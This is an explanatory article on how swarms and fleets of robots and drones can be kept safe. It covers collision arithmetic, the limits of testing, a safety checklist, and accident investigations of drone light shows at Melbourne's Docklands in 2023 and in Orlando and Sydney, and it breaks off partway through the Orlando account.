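# Whether swarms and teams of agents can be trusted to stay safe while they pursue a common goal

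## What a swarm must do besides its task

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment and affect one another. An agent here is a robot, vehicle or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot, a driverless taxi or a language model that reads and replies to messages. Engineers call a large group of similar agents a swarm. The word comes from insects such as ants and bees, which do things together that no single insect could do, with nobody in charge. Roboticists have tried for about two decades to make machines that can do the same.

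A swarm has a common goal, the task that its operators want the group to achieve, such as mapping pollution in a harbour or drawing a picture in the night sky. It must also respect safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold throughout, however well the task is going. Partly meeting a safety constraint counts for little. A swarm that delivers 98 of 100 parcels has done its task fairly well, but it has failed on safety if it hits two of the 100 pedestrians it meets.

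Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. They link it to dependability, the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. The word "justifiably" matters because trust, how far people rely on a system, can differ from trustworthiness, how far the system deserves that reliance. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, call an autonomous system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation bring about good outcomes and limit harmful ones. They note that trust can come and go, and that people may lose trust in a system even when it operates perfectly safely. It is more dangerous for people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it, as when a crowd stands under a formation of drones because last year's show went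 well.

### Self-organising swarms and scripted fleets

Şahin (2005), in *Swarm robotics*, proposed a definition of the field because he feared the term's meaning would drift. He defined swarm robotics as the study of how to design large numbers of relatively simple robots so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their local interactions with each other and their environment. Such a swarm is self-organising. In one laboratory demonstration, which *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) credits to Rubenstein and colleagues, a thousand simple robots followed local rules to assemble themselves into prescribed shapes.

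A drone light show also makes shapes and may look much like a swarm from the ground, but a central plan fixes each drone's path before take-off. "Fleet" is a looser term for many machines under one operator, whether or not they coordinate.

In a scripted fleet, an engineer can check in advance that every path is safe, but a drone that the wind pushes off its path may have no rule for dealing with the neighbour it is drifting towards. Agents in a self-organising swarm can react to their neighbours, but nobody can work out the group's behaviour from a plan.

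There is some dispute about whether anyone uses self-organising swarms outside the laboratory. In *Towards applied swarm robotics*, Kegeleirs and Birattari (June 2025) wrote that nobody had yet reported a commercial or industrial deployment, though in their abstract they say only that such use is not widespread. They attribute much of this to the robots that researchers can afford, which have noisy sensors and unreliable motors. In many "foraging" experiments, the robots carry no real objects. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, also knew of no commercial deployment.

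Two companies may provide counter-examples to the 2025 claim. Francis (2020) reported in *Agilox applies artificial swarm intelligence to its warehouse robots* that the manufacturer Agilox was offering "completely decentralized autonomy" in its warehouse vehicles. If the vendor's description is accurate, the 2025 claim is too strong. The Australian company SwarmFarm has more than 135 robots working in fields, according to the Queensland Department of Primary Industries, but neither that number nor the company's name shows whether the robots coordinate.

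The war in Ukraine provides better evidence. Fink and Westlake, who develop swarm systems themselves, write in *NATO Drones* (2026) that Ukraine already uses such systems, and they credit software from the company Swarmer with supporting more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. By their account, one operator supervises several drones and makes the final decision on whether to engage. Artem Veselov uses the word "swarm" more sparingly in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). He writes that a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo rather than a swarm, and that most Russian raids with hundreds of drones are of this kind. He does grant that Swarmer's drones can divide roles among themselves and adjust to losses, in groups of three, eight or at most twenty-five. Other group control in service is clearly centralized. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's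 *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map, software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group, and the operator flies the last minutes by hand. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month this way.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a swarm. In *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, Hauert (2026) wants to drop the requirement that robots rely only on local sensing and interaction, and Kegeleirs and Birattari likewise argue that a swarm may use central components where they help. A looser definition counts more systems as swarms. Under the strict one, a few small groups in combat come close to qualifying, and large self-organising swarms remain in laboratories. *SwarmNxt* (2026), which presents an open-source platform for flying swarms, still treats fully autonomous operation in search and rescue as a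 research topic. The fleets of hundreds of robots that the public encounters follow a script or take instructions from a dispatcher.

### Four constraints

Scripted or self-organising, a group that works outside a cage has to satisfy at least four constraints besides its task.

A swarm must keep its members physically apart, so that two drones in formation do not touch. It must also manage contact with people, so that a courier robot on a pavement, for example, does not trip a pedestrian. Its response time, the interval between a hazard or a question arising and an effective action or answer, must be short enough. A robot that notices a child on the road but brakes two seconds too late still hits the child. The swarm must also protect information. In Hunt and Hauert's example, a competitor would like to know which products the robots in a warehouse are handling. Their remedy is to have the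 robots work without identifying what is in the load.

The distance a robot needs to avoid a collision depends on how quickly it can respond. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes outdoor trials in which researchers deliberately tried to force 140 collisions. The robots' software detected every one, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and the robots avoided them all. A robot moving at ten metres a second covers 32 metres in that time, which is comfortable if it can compute, communicate and brake within that distance. The researchers found that their method depended heavily on the hardware running it, and they warn that a theoretically sound solution can fall short when designers neglect such limits. The average warning time is also a poor guide to the shortest, which matters most.

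Information security has received the least attention. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) describes it as largely "an afterthought" in swarm robotics, and Kegeleirs and Birattari say secure data storage and sharing are overlooked. They say a swarm has some natural protection because each robot holds only a fragment of the data, but an attacker can capture a robot or slip a false one into the group.

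The task score measures none of the four. Suppose the robots in a warehouse swarm fetch every order on time but tend to gather in front of a fire exit while they wait for work. The figures for the month would be excellent, and people would not learn about the problem until someone needed the exit.

A long record of success is also weaker evidence than it looks. If no accident has happened in *n* independent runs, the accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a 3% accident rate. By the same rule, the 140 forced collisions are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%, and that limit applies only to situations like those in the trials. They are still much better evidence than 140 ordinary flights, because two drones may never come near each other on an ordinary flight, which leaves the rule that should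 keep them apart untested.

The constraints can also conflict with the task and with each other. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a driverless car in a market square full of people who wander across the road. The car is safest if it waits until the way is completely clear, but on a busy day it may have to creep forward to make any progress, which is less safe.

Stopping causes more trouble when there are several vehicles, because it protects the one that stops but may harm everyone else. Winfield and colleagues want courier robots to stop when a collision threatens, and they also want the swarm not to gather on roads or at hospital entrances. Both demands are sensible, but they can conflict. If a dozen robots meet in a hospital doorway and each stops for the one in front, an ambulance crew cannot get in. Sharing information involves a similar trade-off, because broadcasting their positions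 helps drones keep apart but may also make them easier for anyone with a receiver to track.

In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) think that designing large swarms for the real world is currently a "mess", the organisational theorist Russell Ackoff's term for a system of problems so entangled that nobody can solve them one at a time. They include safety and security among these problems.

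### The arithmetic of size

In a group of *n* agents, any two can come too close to each other. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Most pairs never meet, and an agent with a good local rule only needs to watch its neighbours. But a planner who wants to guarantee that no two drones will touch has to rule out contact between every pair.

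Failures add up as well. If each agent fails during a mission with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, then all *n* agents survive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, one failure in a thousand missions, the figures are these:

| Agents | Pairs | Chance that at least one agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10% |
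| 500 | 124,750 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 63% |

Even if each drone fails only once in a thousand flights, an operator who flies 500 of them a night should expect at least one failure on about two nights in five.

Swarm engineers reply that no member of a swarm is indispensable, which is a good answer as far as the task goes. Winfield and colleagues even say that robustness comes automatically with the swarm approach, since other robots can take over from one that breaks down. But this redundancy doesn't keep people safe. If one drone fails in a light show of 500, the display loses only a dot, but the drone falls, and the 499 still flying do nothing to protect anyone underneath. In its introduction to an interview with Winfield, the robotics site Robohub lists robot failures among the difficulties of swarms, because more robots make failures more probable and those failures may disrupt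 the swarm's purpose.

The 39% figure assumes that agents fail independently, which is wrong for most fleets. The drones in a show run the same software, get their position from the same satellites and fly in the same wind. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or defect makes many agents fail together. Wind caused one in 2023, when a show of 500 drones over Melbourne's Docklands went wrong.

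If each of 500 drones fails independently with probability *p* = 0.001 on a given night, the chance that at least one fails is 39%, the chance that five or more fail is about 1 in 6,000, and the chance that all 500 fail is about 10<sup>-1500</sup>. Suppose instead that the only possible failure is a shared defect that strikes on one night in a thousand and takes down every drone. Each drone still fails once in a thousand flights, but the chance of any failure drops to 0.1%, and the chance of losing the entire fleet rises to 0.1%.

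Real fleets lie in between. If only a tenth of each drone's risk comes from a shared defect of this kind, the operator loses every drone on one night in ten thousand, which no calculation that assumes independent failures would predict. Testing a single drone, however thoroughly, can't distinguish these cases, because the drone fails equally often in all of them.

A swarm has no central computer whose crash would halt the group, but its robots can still all fail from the same cause. Winfield and colleagues write that a swarm has "no common-mode failure point" because its control is completely decentralised. They are right about control, but in the same passage they describe the robots of a swarm as typically homogeneous, and identical robots have identical bugs. The robots are also still exposed to the same signals and weather. Decentralisation may even make a shared bug harder to handle,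 if there is no central point from which an operator can stop all the robots.

### Why testing one agent does not test the group

The dozen courier robots in the doorway each did what their designers intended, and none was programmed to block a hospital. The blockage is emergent behaviour, which means group behaviour that is not written in any single agent's rules. Winfield and colleagues point out that engineers of conventional machines treat emergent properties as bugs to fix, whereas swarm designers want emergence and have to get the wanted kind without the unwanted.

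Abeywickrama and colleagues think swarm engineers have to work out how to specify a swarm's emergent behaviour when it results from the agents' interactions with each other and with the environment. They use "specification" to mean the definitive description that a developer uses to build and check a system. Engineers routinely write one for a single robot, covering details such as its top speed, its braking distance and what it should do when its battery is low. But a swarm's performance depends on what the group does. Testers won't know what to look for unless engineers specify properties of the whole swarm, in a form they can use to develop, verify and monitor it.

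Testing robots one at a time is not enough, because a robot with no neighbours hardly runs the part of its program that deals with them. Testing a small group helps, but behaviour can change as the group grows. Kegeleirs and Birattari cite recent findings that scalability has practical limits even in systems designed to scale, and they complain that the field often assumes fault tolerance, flexibility and scalability instead of verifying them. They also describe what they call the deployment gap, where control software that works on one type of robot may fail on another. Swarms also tend to involve chance, so one good run does not guarantee that the next will be good.

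A swarm's size also makes it hard to prove mathematically that the swarm is safe. A program that checks every possible situation has to consider all combinations of the robots' states. If each robot can be in just ten states, two robots have 100 combinations and 500 robots have 10⁵⁰⁰, far more than any computer could check. Later methods avoid the full count by working with probabilities or samples, but they give less certainty or require more expert labour. Other researchers, such as Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), have worked on a process for assuring the safety of emergent behaviour, using a robot cloakroom as their case. Such work usually produces an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

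### Hunt and Hauert's ten questions

Hunt and Hauert propose a more modest tool, a checklist of ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before they release a swarm into the real world. They try it out on an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots, or "bubblebots", that spread out over an enclosed harbour, measure pollutants and show the readings with coloured lights.

Four of the questions concern how people use and oversee the swarm: whether the use is ethical, whether it complies with the law, whether anyone can analyse failures afterwards, and whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour. For the harbour, Hunt and Hauert suggest a "black box" that keeps short recordings of what the robots sensed and did, and a stop message that an operator on the quay can broadcast through the swarm. The other six questions cover three kinds of harm, with two questions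 about each.

| Harm | From one robot | From the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Can it hurt people, animals or the environment? A bubblebot should be too small to damage a boat and too big for a seabird to eat. | Can the group do so? A hundred robots in one spot could damage boats, and their presence could put animals off their usual feeding. |
| Behavioural | Can its behaviour make operation unsafe? A disturbed sensor could make its light flicker and worry the neighbourhood. | Can the group's behaviour fail? Pollution could go undetected, or a false alarm could disrupt the harbour. |
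| Security | Can someone hack it, for instance by hijacking its radio? | Can someone subvert the group, with planted robots or fake pollutants? |

The most useful feature of the list is that it covers both the individual robots and the swarm. A team that has filled in only the middle column has not yet examined its swarm, only its robots. Winfield and colleagues, including Hauert, later based their scheme for governing swarms on the same ten questions.

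The checklist has limits as a test of safety, and the paper partly acknowledges them by calling it preliminary and the exercise theoretical. The checklist sets no thresholds, such as how fast the stop message must reach the last robot or how often false alarms are tolerable. None of its ten questions directly addresses what could make many robots fail at once.

Even the harbour answers are not entirely consistent. When the bubblebots receive the stop message, they are to head for one area of the harbour so that staff can collect them. Two questions later, Hunt and Hauert warn that robots gathering in one place could damage boats, and they promise an algorithm to prevent dense crowds. An engineer would have to decide which rule takes priority in an emergency, and how close together 100 robots may float until they are collected.

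## Docklands 2023: 500 drones that could not sense each other

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a crew of two launched 500 drones from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands. The drones were to draw pictures over Victoria Harbour for ten minutes as part of a sports event at the nearby stadium. Within three minutes, the crew had lost contact with most of them. In total, 427 went into the harbour, and divers recovered 236 of them.

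The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which looks for causes rather than blame, investigated for two years and published *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* in July 2025. (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft, the regulators' term for a drone.) The report attributes the loss to wind, but much of it examines why two qualified people launched the drones in that wind and why they could do so little afterwards.

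### Separation by timetable

The drones were small quadcopters from the Chinese manufacturer Damoda, 36 centimetres across and 725 grams in weight. Before a show, the crew loads each drone with a list of timed waypoints, which are points in the air and the times the drone should reach them. The lists keep any two drones at least about 1.5 metres apart. In flight, each drone follows its own list and has no sensor to detect its neighbours. Two drones therefore stay apart only if both are in the right place at the right time. A drone that flies at three metres a second and runs half a second late is 1.5 metres from where it should be.

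Ordinary satellite positioning can be several metres out, which is too inaccurate for this. The crew sets up a stationary receiver near the launch site to measure the error in the satellite signals, and the drones use that measurement to correct their positions. This technique, real-time kinematic positioning, reduces the error to centimetres. Eight minutes before launch, all 500 drones had that level of accuracy.

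Most light shows work this way. According to *Security*, a help page for the widely available show-control program Skybrush, drones follow pre-programmed paths by default, and Skybrush's makers know of no other show system with onboard collision avoidance. Researchers have developed control rules that keep robots apart while they move, but the Docklands drones had none.

The ground station, a laptop running Damoda's software, did warn the pilot when a drone was "too far" from its target position. The threshold was 0.8 metres. The ATSB does not compare that figure with the spacing, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose two drones have targets 1.5 metres apart and drift straight towards each other by equal amounts. Their frames touch when their centres are 0.36 metres apart, and by then each has strayed

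(1.5 − 0.36) / 2 = 0.57 metres.

Two drones that stray equally toward each other collide before either triggers a warning. If the 1.5-metre spacing is the clear gap between the frames rather than the distance between centres, each drone can stray 0.75 metres before contact, which is still under the warning threshold. The operator's manual gave a minimum separation of 1.0 metre, and at that spacing the drones collide after straying 0.32 metres each. If only one drone strays at the 1.5-metre spacing, the warning appears 0.34 metres before contact, or about a third of a second at one metre per second.

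The warning was based on each drone's distance from its planned position, and nothing measured the distance between drones. If a steady wind pushed the whole formation a metre south, all 500 drones would set off warnings even though they were no closer to colliding. Drones could also collide without any warning if a gust hit one layer and missed the next.

### From launch to loss of contact

The drones took off into ten layers of 50, stacked above the wharf. They were to hover there briefly and then move out over the water.

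| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch, and a ten-second countdown starts |
| about 18:30:40 | 45 drones show errors for being out of position |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot remarks on more than 50 "too far" errors |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts to move towards the show area |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into one another |
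| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders all drones to hold position, but has not selected any, so the command fails |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every connected drone, and the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to shut off the motors of a drone that has flown away |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| 18:40:11 | The last working drone is back at the launch point |

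In the 30 seconds after the first 45 errors, another 78 drones went out of position. About a quarter of the fleet was in the wrong place when the swarm set off over the harbour, and within 30 seconds more than half was. Nobody had approved the move. It was scripted for that moment, and the drones would carry on unless someone stopped them.

The successful hold command came 66 seconds after the copilot's remark, and the slip with the first command accounts for only five of those seconds. For about half a minute the drones were still above the wharf, where bringing them down would have done far less damage, but the crew watched them and did not order them to land. By the time the copilot asked whether they could land the drones, at 18:32:40, most were offline and the pilot could no longer send them commands.

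### Why the drones sank

The manufacturer's wind limit for these drones was 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The wind reached that limit almost as soon as they took off and was 9.9 metres per second before they left the wharf. As they moved out and climbed, it rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second within 40 seconds. The force of wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the drones faced more than five times as much force at the peak as they would have at their limit.

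A quadcopter holds its position by leaning into the wind, so that part of its thrust pushes against the wind and the rest keeps it up. Damoda found that motors were at full throttle and drones were pitched at up to 53 degrees, an angle at which only about 60% of the thrust points upwards. The motors therefore could not both resist the wind and carry the drone's weight, as the hold command required. The drones bobbed up and down and slowly sank while the ground station still showed most of them in hold mode.

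The ATSB's summary says instead that failsafe modes brought most of the drones down. A failsafe is an action, such as landing, that a drone takes automatically when something is wrong. The recorded modes fit the manufacturer's version better, but the evidence is incomplete because the operator could download flight logs only from drones that had stayed dry. Investigators had the ground station's records and the camera footage for the 427 drones in the water, and the manufacturer did the analysis.

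The ATSB also considered sabotage. Fake satellite signals can make a drone miscalculate its position, but the positions on the pilot's screen matched the camera footage. The ground station recorded no commands other than those from the crew or the drones' own logic. The positioning was working well, but a drone that can measure its position to the centimetre may still lack the power to return to its place.

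### What the crew knew about the wind

The night before, the same crew had cut a test flight down to a brief hover because of strong wind. The forecast for the nearest airport, eleven kilometres away, was for gusts of 28 knots at the time of the show. The drones' limit was 15.6 knots, but the crew expected the wind to ease.

The crew measured the wind with a hand-held meter on the wharf. At 17:54 the meter read 12 knots, and the copilot said that was fine and that 14 was the figure to worry about. The last reading, taken at 18:17, 13 minutes before launch, was 14 knots. The pilot pointed out that nobody knew the wind speed at the height where the drones would fly. The copilot answered that they only had to get the drones up and over the dock.

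Five weeks before the show, the operator had already revised its wind plan to let the pilot send up a single "weather drone" first. The wind plan was an appendix to the event plan, which the pilot had prepared and the copilot had approved. Yet both later told the ATSB that they had not known it was attached, and the pilot believed that the operator had introduced the weather drone only after the accident. The show-day checklist, which pilots did not always consult, mentioned neither the wind plan nor the weather drone. It called for a wind reading every five minutes during the last half-hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity", so the check would lapse when the crew was busiest.

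On New Year's Eve 2022, another operator had lost two of the 400 drones in a display over Horse Guards Parade in London, probably because a gust made them collide. Three months before the Docklands show, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in *UVify IFO 1 and UVify IFO 2* (2023) that this operator was looking for a way to measure wind inside the display area to supplement readings on the ground.

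Damoda's newest software also estimated the wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speed, and showed the highest value in the top right corner of the pilot's screen. Neither pilot knew the number was there. The operator had received the new version in April 2023 with no formal training, and its pilots had learned it through practice flights. The software gave no alert when the reading passed the limit. Both pilots said afterwards that they would have ended the show if they had noticed the reading, which is plausible, though easy to say in hindsight.

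### One pilot, 500 aircraft

The pilot had little attention to spare in the half-hour before launch. A moored boat's 15-metre mast was in the drones' way, so the crew had to move the whole show, which the pilot had never done. A colleague who knew how was due to call at 18:00 but called eight minutes late. The move took up 18 of the pilot's last 30 minutes, and the ATSB estimates that someone familiar with the task would have needed about five. The copilot was current but, by their own account, "rusty", so the pilot also dealt with the client, the harbour authority and the ground staff.

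The pilot was under pressure to go ahead. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the authority had refused a later slot. The operator's new chief executive had travelled to see the show. The copilot, who was also the company's chief remote pilot and senior to the pilot in command, kept saying that conditions were good enough. At 18:29 the copilot read out the last checklist item, a question about how confident the pilot was, and the pilot replied "Terrified", possibly as a joke.

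After take-off, the problem was how the ground station reported errors. It listed them drone by drone and coded the position errors blue, which meant that the pilot should watch them and intervene only if a drone kept moving further away. This is sensible advice for one drone, but when 85 are on the list, the errors almost certainly have a common cause. A single line saying that the wind was over the limit would have been more useful. The software had pop-up windows for faults that affected many drones, such as a command that failed to arrive, but it had none for the wind. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on the future of drone computing, describes screens for large fleets as showing operators either too much detail or too little, and the Docklands screen did both.

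Chemical plants have long experience with alarm floods, which guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines as alarms arriving faster than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The Docklands pilot got 45 in 15 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair because blue errors needed no immediate action, but red errors did, and they went from none to ten in 27 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators should have enough time to carry out the set response to an alarm before the situation gets worse. For a red error, the pilot was supposed to send that drone home and, if this failed, fly it back by hand. This procedure doesn't work for ten drones at once, and the pilot had never seen more than one red error at a time.

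One person can supervise a large group under better conditions. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers yes. Sensors worn by two commanders during a US military exercise in 2021 showed signs of overload in only 3.2% of some 12,000 workload estimates, though an average over shifts lasting hours is little guide to the worst two minutes. Those robots planned their own routes, and the commander usually gave orders to groups while software chose the vehicles. When the commanders had to pick vehicles one by one, they found it tedious and error-prone. When position reports arrived half a minute late, one commander described it as "flying blind". The Docklands pilot ended up in both situations within a minute.

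A sudden increase in the number of drones may make monitoring harder still. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 people, who watched short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and were asked for the colour of the one that vanished. Accuracy dropped when a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before. The volunteers were not pilots and the task was artificial, so this is weak evidence about real crews. But the number of drones that needed watching at Docklands rose by far more than eight.

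### Why the pilot could not call them all home

Most drones have a "return to launch" command, which can be used when a drone misbehaves to send it back to a point above where it took off. The ATSB notes that pilots preferred to use it for single drones or small groups, because sending it to the whole swarm would probably cause multiple collisions.

The timetable guarantees separation only while the drones follow it. One drone might have taken off from the left end of the wharf and be hovering at the right end of the picture, while another has gone the opposite way at the same height. Their planned paths kept them apart on the way out. If both fly straight home at the same speed, they will meet in the middle, and neither has a sensor to prevent it. The planners had checked every pair of drones for collisions during the show, but nobody had checked the straight paths home from wherever the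 drones were when something went wrong.

Even so, the operator's emergency procedures for events such as an intruding aircraft gave the option of ordering all the drones to return or land. Any drone that crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, would also head home automatically, regardless of what was in its path, and at least eleven crossed it.

A hold order avoids the crossing paths, and it has worked elsewhere. Two months before Docklands, 638 drones were finishing a test near Bath in England when several flew out of formation. According to the AAIB's *Uvify Ifo* (2024), the pilot ordered a hold and the whole fleet obeyed. After a second attempt to bring the fleet home, the crew landed the drones in order of altitude. Three had broken arms. Flat batteries in a controller had caused the problem, so the drones still had enough power to hover. The Docklands pilot's choice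 of a hold was reasonable, but the drones there could not hold position in the wind.

Another solution is to plan the return in advance. Skybrush's *Adapt show and plan collective RTH* (return to home) describes a function that computes coordinated routes home from many moments in the show. Skybrush's *Collective RTH* explains that when the pilot triggers this function, the show first continues while the order reaches every drone. Then all the drones slow down along their planned paths until they stop. Because they slow down together, the distances between them in the timetable still hold. After stopping, they fly home on routes the software has already checked against each other.

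Skybrush labels its route-planning function experimental, and the computation can take a long time for a large swarm. The Docklands crew changed their show less than half an hour before launch, so they would have had to recompute the routes in the little time left. Planned routes also help only drones that can still follow them, so they might have saved the fleet while it was above the wharf, but probably not in a wind of 18 metres per second.

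In *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows*, Park, Mok and Au (2026) address the case in which some drones are already falling. They point out that a failsafe which protects one drone can endanger the others, because the base station cannot predict where the drone will go. Their system uses a neural network, trained on simulated failures, to predict many possible paths for each falling drone. From these it estimates the probability *p* that a falling drone will occupy a given small cube of air at a given moment. If the risks are independent, a healthy drone that flies through a series of cubes avoids a collision with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…. The system gives each step a weight of −log(1 − *p*) and finds the path to a safe parking area with the lowest total weight, which is also the path with the highest probability of avoiding a collision.

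In their preliminary experiments, this method did better than simpler ones. But it assumes that most of the fleet is healthy and can get out of the way. At Docklands, up to 397 drones were out of position at once, and the wind that brought some of them down was also pushing the drones that would have had to dodge them.

### Repairs, and what one accident can show

The operator now requires two approved pilots at every show and limits interruptions before launch. It also flies a test drone at show height to measure the wind, which the ATSB accepts as an adequate fix in *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone*. The operator has also added several points in the launch sequence at which the crew decides whether to continue. This last change may be the most valuable because on the night of the Docklands show, the drones left the wharf by default with a quarter of them out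 of place.

The ATSB recommended that Damoda add an active wind alert, and Damoda released one on 20 April 2026. The ATSB closed the matter three days later, noting that the alert opens pop-up windows at three rising wind speeds and that the pilot has to acknowledge each one. In the version used at Docklands, a pop-up blocked every other action until the pilot dismissed it. If the new pop-ups do the same, a pilot in a sudden gust might have to dismiss several before ordering a hold. The ATSB listed a second recommendation, that the operator make sure all its pilots understand new software before they use it, as still open in May 2026.

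The ATSB did not count the missing alert among the causes, reasoning that nobody can tell whether it would have drawn the pilots' attention to a reading they did not know existed. This seems too cautious, since the alert would have been a window in the middle of the screen. The investigators were more confident about the weather drone, which they thought highly likely to have met the same wind as the swarm. A test flight is the stronger remedy because it happens before the swarm takes off, though it cannot detect a gust that arrives five minutes later.

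The ATSB does not report how many shows were flown in similar wind, so this one accident cannot show how often such losses happen. The pilot had completed 32 training flights and shows without an incident, but by the 3/*n* rule that record is compatible with an accident rate as high as about 9%. The operator had never cancelled a show because of wind, so the record may also include few evenings as windy as this one.

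Causes other than wind can also bring down a fleet. Park and colleagues list mass failures in Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and Vietnam between 2018 and 2025. They attribute some to jamming of radio or satellite signals and leave others unexplained. Docklands shows that a fleet can lose 85% of its drones to a single cause even while the positioning works and the drones follow their orders.

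## Orlando 2024 and Sydney 2026: keeping drones away from spectators

The Docklands drones fell into a harbour closed to boats. Most light shows have a crowd close by, so the operator also has to make sure that any drone leaving the formation comes down somewhere empty. In Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, a drone hit and seriously injured a seven-year-old boy after the crew put the protective boundary in the wrong place. In Sydney in May 2026, 89 drones came down beside a crowd, and the operator maintains that its safety systems worked as intended.

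### Two fences and a strip of empty ground

A drone obeys a geofence by comparing its estimated position with a stored map of where it may fly, and reacting if it has crossed the boundary.

American rules normally allow a pilot to fly only one drone at a time, so light shows need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One such waiver, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), allows Sky Elements, which flew the Orlando show, to fly up to 18,825 drones at a site in Texas. It requires four nested areas. The innermost is the flight area, which must contain every path from take-off to landing. A soft fence lies at least five feet (1.5 metres) outside it, and any drone that crosses this fence must automatically return home or land. A hard fence lies beyond the soft one, and a drone that reaches it must shut off its motors. The outermost is a restricted area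 on the ground, which spectators may not enter and staff must watch.

Shutting off a runaway drone's motors in mid-air makes it fall, which limits how far it can travel. Under power, it could fly as far as its battery allows.

The soft fence is gentler, but a drone needs room to stop after crossing it. A drone that crosses at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels another 10 metres. The waiver places the hard fence directly outside the soft one, so a fast drone may have its motors cut while it is already turning back. Some systems allow a grace period. In the show software that Skybrush's *Geofence configuration* describes, the hard fence acts only on drones that have stayed outside the soft fence for a set time. This avoids dropping a healthy drone over a momentary error, but a faulty drone flying towards the crowd at 10 metres per second gets 10 metres closer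 during each second of delay.

Both fences also rely on the drone's estimate of its position, so the empty ground is the only layer that still protects people when that estimate is wrong.

### How wide the empty ground has to be

A drone whose motors stop keeps moving sideways as it falls, like a thrown stone in Skybrush's comparison. If we ignore air resistance, a drone at height *h* falls for √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At a sideways speed *v* it therefore lands

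*d* = *v* √(2*h*/*g*)

from the point below where it lost power. At 120 metres, roughly the normal American height limit of 400 feet, it falls for about 5 seconds. At 10 metres per second it travels about 49 metres in that time. The last row of the table is the 1,250-foot ceiling in the Texas waiver.

| Height | Time to fall | Distance at 5 m/s | Distance at 10 m/s | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
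| 30 m | 2.5 s | 12 m | 25 m | 49 m |
| 60 m | 3.5 s | 17 m | 35 m | 70 m |
| 120 m | 4.9 s | 25 m | 49 m | 99 m |
| 381 m | 8.8 s | 44 m | 88 m | 176 m |

Speed matters more than height. Doubling the speed doubles the distance, but doubling the height adds only about 41%.

Air resistance shortens these distances in still air, but it can lengthen them when the wind blows towards the crowd, because the wind has more time to carry a drone that falls more slowly. Suppose air resistance limits the drone's falling speed to 20 metres per second. The drone then takes about 7.4 seconds to fall 120 metres. If it was flying at 10 metres per second with a wind of 8 metres per second behind it, it lands at least 59 metres away, compared with 49 metres without air resistance.

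The FAA therefore requires a free-fall formula that includes height, starting speed and tailwind, plus a safety factor. It also requires at least 10 more metres of restricted ground for every 100 feet of extra height. For a drone moving at 10 metres per second, the simple formula adds only about 6 metres of ground when the height increases by 100 feet from 120 metres, so this rule leaves some margin.

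A drone of the model used in Orlando landed outside its cleared area in Durham, England, in March 2025. According to the AAIB, 540 drones were flying in an area about 50 metres across, with another 60 metres kept clear on every side. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, corrupted one drone's estimate of its height. Its software calculated that it was sinking and increased the thrust, and the drone climbed to 196 metres, outside the geofence. The motors then cut out, as intended, and the drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the cleared area. The operator is using a larger cleared area until it can fix the underlying fault.

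### Orlando: the file that nobody sent

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements prepared 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, on a small peninsula in Lake Eola. The evening was clear, and the wind two miles away was only 6 knots. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what happened.

During set-up, about five drones failed to accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and about five minutes before the show all 500 drones were on the network. The crew then restarted the whole fleet, and all but two drones showed green. The crew removed those two, and the countdown began.

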